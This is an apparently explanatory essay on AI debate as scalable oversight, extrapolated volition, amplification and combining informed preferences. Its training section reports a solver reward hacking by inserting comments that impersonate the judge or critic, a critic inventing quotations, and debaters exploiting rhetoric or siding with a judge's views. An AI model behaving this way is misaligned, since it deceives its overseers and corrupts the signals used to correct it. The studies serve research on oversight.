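All these proofs rely on a person answering the final question correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which concerns a person questioning a single AI system, allows for mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a false claim passes a check and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. Someone has to estimate both rates for each use.

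A judge's occasional random errors do limited damage, but debaters can search for systematic ones. Suppose she judges 99 out of 100 kinds of claim correctly but always misreads the other kind, such as a risk given as a percentage increase. She misjudges 1% of claims chosen at random, but a dishonest debater that can steer every dispute towards percentage increases could win nearly all its debates.

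Voudouris, Witte and Akata analysed this kind of judge hacking in 2026. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the analysis shows that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and the three researchers suggest diverse juries as a remedy. Developers can also restrict the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking without measures such as word limits.

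A jury works best when its members make different mistakes. If each judge is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong about 22% of the time and a majority of seven about 13%. But if all seven misread percentage increases, the same misleading figure can fool them all, and adding more judges with the same weakness won't help. The jury should include people with different training and habits of thought, and ideally the developer would test it on the claims a dishonest debater would choose rather than on typical ones.

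This reasoning applies to questions with a right answer. Judges who disagree about risk and comfort may want different things, in which case a majority verdict doesn't correct anyone's error.

### The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Irving

It is much less clear whether human judgement can withstand debaters far more capable than any person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about AI alignment, has argued since 2002 that such a system might talk someone into doing something dangerous through text alone. In their original proposal, Irving and colleagues took this risk seriously but thought a single short sentence was unlikely to be enough, so the rules could keep statements short and let the opponent warn the judge. They admitted some unease about this defence. If it works only because both systems happen to stay honest throughout training, it may fail when one of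 them suddenly stops.

Yudkowsky and Irving discussed their differences, including over scalable oversight, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't evaluate unaided, and debate is one proposed solution. Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman AI is more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving, now chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

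The theory of debate can't settle whether Irving's optimism or Yudkowsky's pessimism is right, because it assumes a judge who is reliable enough at the final step. Irving's optimism has some support on factual questions, since even a brilliant liar can lose to an opponent who knows which table to check. Yudkowsky's pessimism is harder to answer on questions of value. A superhuman debater might know which true story about deafness would move Ruth's figure from 6 to 15. Its opponent could move the figure back with another story, but couldn't refute the first one, because it was true.

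## What experiments with debate have found

Only experiments can show whether real judges are reliable enough for debate to work. Nearly all experiments so far use questions with known answers, so that researchers can count how often the judge is right.

In the first experiments, in 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. Later experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. In the setup explained in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can show the judge verified quotations from it. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, experiments in 2023 and 2024 found judges more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But when judges could see everything the debaters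 saw, they were not consistently more accurate with debate than judges who answered alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy from training debaters, after earlier work had failed to find one.

### People as judges

Experiments with a hidden story test whether debaters can bring out facts that the judge lacks. But people who evaluate AI answers often also start with false beliefs, which a debate has to correct. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them whether various factual claims about it were true. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

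When the adviser contradicted people, those who were wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time, but those who were right kept their answer only 49% of the time. Because more people started out right than wrong, the adviser did slightly more harm than good. Debate protected correct beliefs better, at least among people with mainstream views, who went from right to wrong in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. For sceptics, the difference was too small to be sure of.

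Carro and colleagues tested more people in October 2026, collecting 507 judgements across five experiments. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. About half the participants started with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to accept the false statement that US policy in the 1970s only supported exploratory research. The true statement in that pair is that the policy restricted an existing market.

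Each person judged one exchange. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. The researchers also tested AI models as judges.

| Judges | Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
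| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for individuals is equivalent to 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 (about 58%) after it. This is good evidence that debate corrected mistakes, but weaker evidence that it made people reliable, because guessing would give 50% and the final score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The debate group also started well below the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct. Still, Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern with different people, topics and debaters, which makes it less likely that the result was due to chance.

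Debate may also help people with related questions. In another of the experiments, people read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who judged the debated statement, but this was not clearly better than guessing.

Voting helped more than discussion. Weighted voting gives more influence to people who say they are more confident, and judgements with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. The researchers calculated the votes afterwards from individual judgements. Discussing a debate after reading it did not improve groups' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

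Most AI judges gained little from debate, and some lost accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved, Claude Sonnet 4 probably got worse, and the small Gemma model did no better than guessing after reading the debates. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to adopt a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13% before debate to 8% after. Enlarging a panel of AI judges from three to seven didn't reliably help. In three-judge panels made of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up in 26% of discussions, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it in 18%. In panels that mixed different models and personas, lone judges were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to give up a right one.

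Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges had probably seen most of the relevant facts in training, so a debate could add little and might confuse them. Rahman and colleagues got better results from AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, more often than the human judges. All the AI judges in the two studies are now at least about a year old, so the results are better evidence of when debate helps than of how well the best current models could judge.

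### What rhetoric and speaking order can do

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, also from October 2026, tested what happens when a debater tries to exploit its judges, which no debater in the studies above had been trained to do. The researchers used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both knew the same facts and were told not to invent any. An AI model then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four rhetorical strategies, sometimes helping the debater who was right and sometimes the one who was wrong. This produced 68 debates, including one unaltered debate for each story. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit.

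| Strategy | What the debater did | Shift towards that debater |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Arranged information so that first impressions would dominate | 9.2 points |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal language that added nothing | 7.2 points |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length, with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 points |

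The average shift was 8.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In an evenly balanced case, a debater who used one of these strategies would therefore win about 59% of the time, whether or not it was right. The study was too small to confirm the effect of any single strategy.

The real effect of such rhetoric could be smaller, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the rewritten side and moved none away. They were therefore testing promising manipulations rather than typical ones. The effect could also be larger, because they wrote the manipulations without feedback from human judges, and a debater trained on thousands of human verdicts could find more effective ones.

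Speaking order mattered more than any of the four strategies. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the debater who was right spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. A developer can largely correct for this by showing each order to half the judges, as Carro and colleagues did. Rhetoric is harder to correct for, because someone has to recognise it first. Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a biased style. Those who could chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

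The two studies are compatible, since people can learn something from two plain arguments and still be vulnerable to a debater who argues manipulatively. If both debaters use the same tricks, the effects may partly cancel out. The danger is greater when only one of them does, perhaps because the other is trying to be fair. Judges might do better with instructions to look for certain kinds of evidence. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, although people who are good at solving mysteries may simply pay more attention to such evidence.

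### Training a model through debate

In their August 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still works when a model can learn from its judge's mistakes. They gave one model two roles on competition-style mathematics problems. The model answers a problem as the solver, then sees the solution and argues against it as the critic. A weaker AI judge then votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

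The judge, which was not updated during training, could solve only about two-thirds of the problems itself. The researchers compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge sees only the solution, and with training that rewards the solver for matching the true answer.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
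| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and training on the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). This gain is modest and comes from only four debate runs and three RLAIF runs. More importantly, after accuracy peaked under RLAIF, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Under debate, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer.

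Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training. A method whose accuracy stays near its peak is therefore useful even if that peak is only slightly higher than another method's.

This result depended on limiting the length of the critic's arguments. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues write in their summary of the work that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Once correct solutions lose nearly as often as wrong ones, the solver has little to gain from being correct. The critic also has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack.

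Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

Even with a limit, the critic was not especially honest. Its usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for attacking them, and it learned to quibble about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered, the critic also invented quotations. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, and it improved only slowly.

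As one alternative to adding a critic, they showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, which is how developers collect comparisons from raters to train preference models. The solver learned to fool the judge faster than in ordinary RLAIF, because the judge's choices depended on more than correctness.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026. There too, a model trained by debate became more accurate at mathematics, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable as training went on. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems before training, so there were fewer real errors for a critic to find. The comparison suggests that debate can improve the answers even while the critic is fooling the judge,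 and that researchers should measure the accuracy of the answers and the reliability of the judge separately.

### When a critic is worth having

It is unclear whether the critic has to learn. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that the judge scored best for each side. On programming and formal proof problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate, and adding a critic reduced this problem. Selecting stronger critiques made no clear difference. But when Kenton and colleagues tried critics that did not learn, the results were no better than RLAIF, and they concluded that the critic must train alongside the solver.

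The two teams may disagree because they applied different amounts of optimization pressure. A fixed critic may be enough to help a judge choose among a few dozen solutions, but not when the solver can learn what the critic misses over a whole training run. Arcadia Alignment also raises this possibility. Its main results come from only 28 questions.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked when a critic helps a judge even without training. The solver chose its own answer, and the critic could agree or disagree. This made the consultancy condition fairer than in earlier studies, because the adviser never had to defend an answer it considered wrong. In three of five pairs of stronger and weaker models, adding the critic made the judge better at classifying answers to programming and logic problems. The judge accepted fewer wrong answers and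 rejected few additional right ones. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In the failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic was present. It tended to summarise the critic's objection as testimony instead of testing it. Almost all the benefit came from the first critique, and further replies added nothing. The follow-up paper *When does debate help a weak judge?* added mathematics problems and concluded that the judge must also be above some minimum level of ability.

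Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, but both conditions are worth testing before relying on a debate. In the treatment case, a developer could plant false statements about hearing loss in some answers, then measure whether the critic finds more of them than the judge does alone and whether the judge looks up the disputed figures.

### What carries over to preferences

Irving and colleagues proposed debate to help AI systems learn complex human goals and preferences, and OpenAI introduced it in 2018 using the example question of where to go on holiday. Most later experiments instead used questions with an answer key. Their results apply best to the factual part of a preference. If debate can correct someone's beliefs about supersonic aircraft, it can probably also correct Ruth's belief that only people with kidney disease lose their hearing.

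These results carry over less well to how she should weigh that risk. Suppose 55 in 100 informed people would want the assistant to recommend the treatment after a plainly argued debate. If the debater who opposes it uses one of the four rhetorical strategies, and the effect is the same as in the detective stories, only about 46 would. Most people would then no longer want the recommendation, and unlike in the detective stories, there is no known culprit to show which verdict was right. A larger majority is more likely to survive the same effect. If 80 in 100 would choose answer B after a plain debate, about 71 would still choose it after a manipulative one.

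The lack of an answer key also makes judge hacking hard to detect. Kenton and colleagues could detect it because they knew which solutions were correct. In a debate about Ruth's treatment, a rising reward could mean that the answers are getting better or that the debaters are learning what persuades the judge. For tasks without clear answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful AI judge as a stand-in for the truth. That could expose false claims, but on a question of value it would only measure agreement with that judge, whose priorities may differ from Ruth's.

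A debate that works well for training may also be a poor way to inform people. Kenton and colleagues don't mind if the critic lies, because they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. But if a developer wants to learn a human judge's informed preference, a lie that the judge believes leaves her less informed, so her verdict is not the informed preference the developer wanted.

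*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) did use questions without right answers. Four AI models debated 145 moral dilemmas and contentious opinions, with another AI model as the judge. The researchers first recorded which side each model took, and kept only the questions on which every model's answer stayed the same when they reworded the question. They then described to each model a judge whose outlook conflicted with its view, and let it choose which side to defend.

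When the models had a description of the judge, they often abandoned their own view and chose the side she would probably favour, which they rarely did otherwise. This is a problem for eliciting informed preferences, because a debater that argues for what the judge already believes may only give her better reasons to believe it. The study guarded against this by assigning the opposite side to the other debater. If both debaters could choose freely, both might argue for the judge's existing opinion, and she would hear no argument against it.

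The models also won more often when they defended their own view, which the researchers take as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have had opinions of its own. It was told to be objective and did not play the person described, yet it chose the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, whoever was debating. If it shared the debaters' opinions, they would win more often with those opinions even if sincerity gave them no advantage. When a different AI model compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

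The study has no human judges and doesn't measure whether verdicts were well informed, so it can't show whether debate brings people closer to their informed preferences. It shows only that debaters' choices and success can depend on opinions that nobody has shown to be correct. If a capable model argues best for what it believes, that helps on factual questions, because its beliefs are often true. But it could pull Ruth towards the model's priorities on a question of value, for instance if the model regards deafness as a tragedy and argues that side better.

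## Extrapolating to judgements that nobody can actually make

In a debate, a person still hears the arguments and gives a verdict. But before risking her hearing, Ruth might want to know what she would decide if she had read every trial report, spent years talking with deaf people and considered every objection to her view. She will never do all that, so an assistant would have to predict her judgement in order to act on it.

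Extrapolation means predicting a judgement that nobody can actually make, such as what Ruth would think after a century of reflection. Preference models also predict judgements that nobody has made, but a developer can check those predictions by briefing another rater and asking. The best-known proposals use extrapolation to set the whole goal of a very powerful AI system.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

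In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says his volition is for box B. In this simple case, a volition is just an informed preference.

Yudkowsky then extends the idea by having the system predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The third condition goes beyond correcting factual mistakes. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, when really he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If he would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, the murder is not part of his volition. Yudkowsky includes the fourth condition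 because people's views develop through contact with others, so the system shouldn't predict what each person would become alone.

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable it is, and muddle is how much it contradicts itself. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The distance is short if a table in a trial report would change Ruth's mind at once. It is medium if she would need years of education to see the point, and long if she would find the result incomprehensible, as Carlsmith found his vastly enhanced self.

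The system acts only where people's extrapolated volitions cohere, meaning that many strongly agree and few strongly object. The strength and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something also requires less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand. The system shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that already exists.

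Where the extrapolations diverge, the system leaves options open and waits for people to decide. If the extrapolations are too chaotic to predict, it calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down safely. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips while disagreeing about pizza toppings. The system should then stop people from being turned into paperclips without interfering in their choice of toppings.

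*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that the proposal presents moral disagreement as the product of misunderstanding or too little time to think. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also declines to assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. These criticisms apply more to the hope behind the proposal than to its rules, which allow for lasting disagreement. But if extrapolated people agreed only about avoiding catastrophes, the system would have little guidance on anything else, including whether a frightened patient should get answer A or answer B.

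Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused a procedure for asking what people want with a description of a good world to live in. He moved the rules about agreement into the description, because requiring broad agreement for every change could make a flawed first version too hard to replace.

According to Arbital, nobody should try this with their first advanced AI, which should have a limited task instead. A note added in 2023 and signed "EY" says that it probably wasn't a good idea for unenhanced humans to try at all. EY also accepts an objection by Thomas Cederborg to one way of combining volitions, in which people bargain and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose 99% of people would create a world worth 1 to everyone else, and 1% would create a hell worth −100. Choosing a dictator at random is then worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01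 on average, which is worse than getting nothing, so the 1% could demand almost everything in return for doing no harm.

### One person in an ideal environment

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make the goal precise. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI system a way to work out what is valuable instead of a list of values. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the general idea as a formula:

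U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The system then chooses the action with the highest expected value of U.

The blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains Christiano's version, which specifies the process. It takes a mathematical model of one human brain and describes an environment where that brain can spend centuries thinking about what is good. U is whatever scoring rule the person finally produces. This defines a goal even if nobody runs the simulation. The essay compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but impossible to count. Mathematicians can still estimate that number closely, and the hope is that an AI system could estimate U similarly. It might predict with high confidence, for example, that hardly anyone would spend centuries thinking and then ask for a universe of paperclips.

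Christiano presented this as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions, though he did not consider it an adequate solution. Its precision makes it easier to criticise. For instance, the simulated person's situation is close to the padded cell that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid, and a mind alone for centuries might become obsessive or strange in ways that the original person would reject.

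### Consulting copies of oneself

Christiano later described a different ideal, which he calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A man called Hugh answers a question with the help of a machine. The machine answers the questions Hugh asks it exactly as he would if he had the same machine, so in effect he is consulting copies of himself, who can consult further copies.

Suppose each copy works for an hour and may ask three smaller questions, and the copies go five levels down. Then 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 copies contribute, and Hugh's answer draws on 364 hours of thought, although no copy has worked for more than an hour.

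Nobody can copy Hugh, but a developer can train a model to approximate the arrangement. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls a person answering with access to a model M the "amplification" of M, and describes a simple training loop:

1. A person answers a question, putting smaller questions to the current model along the way.
2. The developer trains the model to imitate the answers that the person and model produce together.
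3. The person repeats the process with the improved model.

For the treatment question, the person might ask the model how common hearing loss is and whether frightened patients remember warnings, then combine the replies. After training, the model gives the combined answer directly, and the person can ask it something harder. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) showed that this kind of method could efficiently learn complex behaviour in algorithmic tasks.

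Such tasks divide neatly into parts, so one copy can check a trial report while another looks for objections. Probably not all reflection can be divided this way. Ruth's figure changed after a month in which she had time to calm down, and copies that each work for one hour can't replace that month, however many there are.

Each proposal leaves someone to choose who does the reflecting, where they do it and when they stop.

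| Proposal | Starting person | Environment | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone now alive | A predicted future in which people learn and mature together | No fixed end, but predictions count for less as they become uncertain or hard to explain |
| Indirect normativity (2012) | A model of one person's brain | A simulation designed for reflection | The person produces a scoring rule |
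| HCH | One person, copied | A question and a machine that answers as the person would | None in the ideal version |
| Amplification | Whoever answers the training questions | The same, with an imperfect model as the machine | The developer ends training |

### How well language models predict reflection

A developer could ask a language model what Ruth would think after reflecting, or have it simulate her discussing the treatment with others. Several studies from 2026 compared such predictions with what people concluded after short periods of reflection, which should be the easiest kind to predict.

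The most favourable result comes from *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026). 391 people in the UK gave their views on three topics, read Reddit comments and answered again. Six models each predicted the second answers from a profile of the person. When the models also had the person's real first answer, five of the six showed no consistent bias, although their errors for individuals varied considerably in size. When they had to predict the first answer as well, all six failed. They also predicted changes of mind that were smaller and more frequent than the real ones, and couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing.

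Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 US voters received balanced briefings and deliberated. Five of the survey questions measured hostility towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 10. Five language models answered the same questions in the role of these voters, before and after reading a briefing.

| Who answered | Average change in hostility |
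|---|---|
| The voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

The voters had also talked to one another, whereas the models had only read, so the comparison isn't exact. But when the researchers replaced the political briefing with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, hostility still fell by 0.75 in both models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Gemini. At least some of the simulated change therefore had nothing to do with learning about politics.

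All of these models are now fairly old. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including two versions of GPT-6, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. It simulated a 2017 South Korean panel on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Each model played 498 real respondents, described by age, sex, province, occupation and party, who read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six.

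Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. In the simulated debates, all six models ended with a majority against resuming. Their final support was between 31% and 49%, which missed the panel's final figure by 10 to 29 points. Predicting that the panel's first answers would not change would have missed it by about 2 points.

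The debates also had little effect on the outcome. When simulated people spoke but never saw what the others said, the final figures differed from the debates' by at most 9 points. Giving the models each respondent's real first answer brought the results closer to the panel's, mostly because the simulated people kept to the side they had been told they held. The real event was much richer than the simulation, with experts and moderators, and models that reason before answering might do better. Even so, developers don't yet have good grounds for simulating people's reflection instead of asking people to reflect.

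*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports a fault that would be especially damaging for coherent extrapolated volition, because a system that acts where people would agree is dangerous if it predicts agreement too readily.

### Predictions that nobody can check

Developers can test predictions about a weekend of reflection, but not about a century of it. A developer could ask a system to predict what Ruth will think in a month, check the prediction against her actual view, then try the same with a year. Failure would be a good reason to distrust longer predictions, but success would be much weaker evidence for them, because a model that accurately predicts how people calm down might still be unable to predict how they would change over 100 years.

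Arbital describes a dilemma about whether anyone should inspect the extrapolated result before the system acts on it. If the ancient Greeks had built such a system, they might have rejected the result because it contained no glorious deaths in battle. But without inspecting it, they would have missed a fault that turned their world into paperclips. One suggested compromise is to let a single person see the result and say only whether to proceed. This limits the temptation to rewrite the result, but the inspector still judges it by the unimproved standards that extrapolation was supposed to replace.

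*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, proposes requiring accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules as a minimum that no extrapolation can override. Developers can already check a system's accuracy and competence. The honesty requirement would forbid an assistant from telling Ruth a comforting lie, even if it predicts that her wiser self would approve. These requirements protect her from some bad predictions but don't make the others easier to check.

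### Errors that grow

Small chances of error also add up. If each of the 364 copies has a 1% chance of making a mistake that spoils the answer, the chance that none does is under 3%. If the copies catch 99% of one another's mistakes, that chance rises to 96%. But they are all copies of Hugh, so they will tend to miss the same things, as jurors do when they all misread percentage increases.

A consistent bias is worse. Suppose people's hostility actually fell by 0.21 points in each of ten rounds of reflection, for a total of 2.1. A model that predicted a fall of 1.04 each time would predict a total fall of 10.4 points, more than the whole scale.

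The models in the UK study did much better when they started from people's real views, which suggests a remedy. A system could predict one short step, ask the person, and start the next prediction from their answer. Christiano has moved in a similar direction. His later definition of the goal relies on predictions about people living in the real world under the protection of their AI systems, partly because imaginary people very unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions. Asking people often keeps the errors small, but the process can then go no faster than they can answer.

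### Starting points that settle the result

Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each good by its own standards. He hoped that people's extrapolated volitions could improve on the programmers' first definition, which would then only have to be good enough to start with. But that definition still determines who judges the improvements, much as Ruth might approve of the headphones only because she had worn them.

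Extrapolations from different starting points can converge on a wrong answer, so convergence alone doesn't show that the answer is right. In their other experiments, on Korean environmental and family policy, Jang and colleagues started simulated groups with everyone on one side, everyone on the other, or an even split. On six of seven questions, the groups finished close together. Yet on five of the seven, the real population's view lay outside the range of those endpoints, because the groups were converging on the model's own leaning. Using several models doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since all six were wrong about the reactors in the same direction.

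### Postponing choices and checking nearer judgements

Yudkowsky proposed keeping options open under uncertainty, which doesn't require predicting the endpoint correctly. If Ruth can start the treatment next month with the same chance of success, waiting means another month of symptoms but preserves her hearing while she thinks. But waiting can be irreversible too. If her illness is getting worse, she may lose the chance of relief during that month, and the assistant then needs a judgement she can make now.

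Extrapolation can also be used only to check such judgements. Suppose Ruth has read the fact sheet and wants the treatment, but the assistant predicts that she would refuse it after years of reflection. The assistant could look for the consideration that would change her mind, rather than act on the prediction. For example, she might teach music and not have thought about what hearing loss would do to her work. She can judge that for herself in a few minutes. If the assistant can't find a reason that she recognises, the prediction should carry little weight. Jang and colleagues likewise see more promise in using simulated deliberation to bring out arguments than to stand in for the public.

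Yudkowsky proposed a similar limit for people, though not for superintelligent systems. He argued that a helpful friend shouldn't extrapolate someone's wishes beyond the point where that person would readily agree, because people predict each other too unreliably and are too tempted to run each other's lives. If the person has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept their decision. Today's language models predict changes of mind badly enough that the same limit should apply to them.

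## Combining the informed preferences of people who disagree

People's informed preferences will conflict, whether developers ask for them or predict them. In the treatment example, 80 in 100 informed raters wanted answer B and 20 wanted answer A. A developer who sets one default for everybody has to combine these views. It helps to first find out how much of the disagreement comes from missing facts, because a briefing can remove that part.

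### How much disagreement information removes

One way to measure disagreement is the chance that two people picked at random want different things. In the half-informed pool, 55% of raters choose B, so two picked at random disagree about 50% of the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45). Once everyone is informed, 80% choose B and the chance of disagreement falls to 32%. Ignorance therefore accounts for roughly a third of the disagreement in this example.

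Real deliberation may remove much less disagreement. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public receives balanced briefing materials, discusses the issue and answers the same questions before and after. The South Korean panel on nuclear reactors worked similarly. Among members who took a side, the chance that two of them disagreed fell only from 49% to 48%. Some members may have switched in opposite directions, which these totals would not show. But about 41% still opposed the reactors at the end, and it is hard to dismiss them all as uninformed.

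Asking for more detail can also uncover disagreement. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found this when it examined what people meant by truthfulness. Suppose one person equates truth with expert consensus and another wants every worldview given equal weight. If an assistant were asked whether a vaccine is safe, each would reject the answer that the other considers truthful. Both would vote for the principle "AI should be truthful", so a large majority for it would not settle how the assistant should answer.

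People disagreed about guardrails, meaning limits on what an AI system will say or do. Of the 162 people who mentioned them, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and the rest had mixed feelings. The researchers call this dispute "ultimately moral, not empirical". That may be largely right, but these were short answers from people who had not been briefed, and some of the complaints were about errors, such as guardrails wrongly blocking people's own fiction. A developer could show both sides how often guardrails prevent harm and how often they block harmless requests, then ask them again.

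Some of the remaining disagreement doesn't need a collective decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when a system has little effect on other people, each person can have one that follows their own goals. For example, an assistant can give the short answer to patients who are known to want it. Developers need to combine preferences when they set defaults for people whose preferences aren't known yet, and when one person's choice affects others.

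### Five informed people and two voting rules

Suppose five people have to choose a default for a medical assistant. They have all read the fact sheet and heard one another's reasons. The assistant could state the risk of hearing loss immediately (Tell), ask patients how much they want to know (Ask), or mention the risk only if a patient brings it up (Wait). Three think patients are entitled to the facts, and rank Tell over Ask over Wait. The other two think nobody should have to hear frightening news uninvited, and rank Ask over Wait over Tell.

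One rule compares the policies in pairs. Tell wins because it beats both Ask and Wait by three votes to two. The Borda count overruled an informed majority in the earlier example with the rambling answer C, and it can do so even when everyone is informed. In the version from Shah's lecture on voting rules, an option ranked in place k out of m gets m − k points, so the places here are worth 2, 1 and 0.

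| Policy | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| Ask | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| Wait | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

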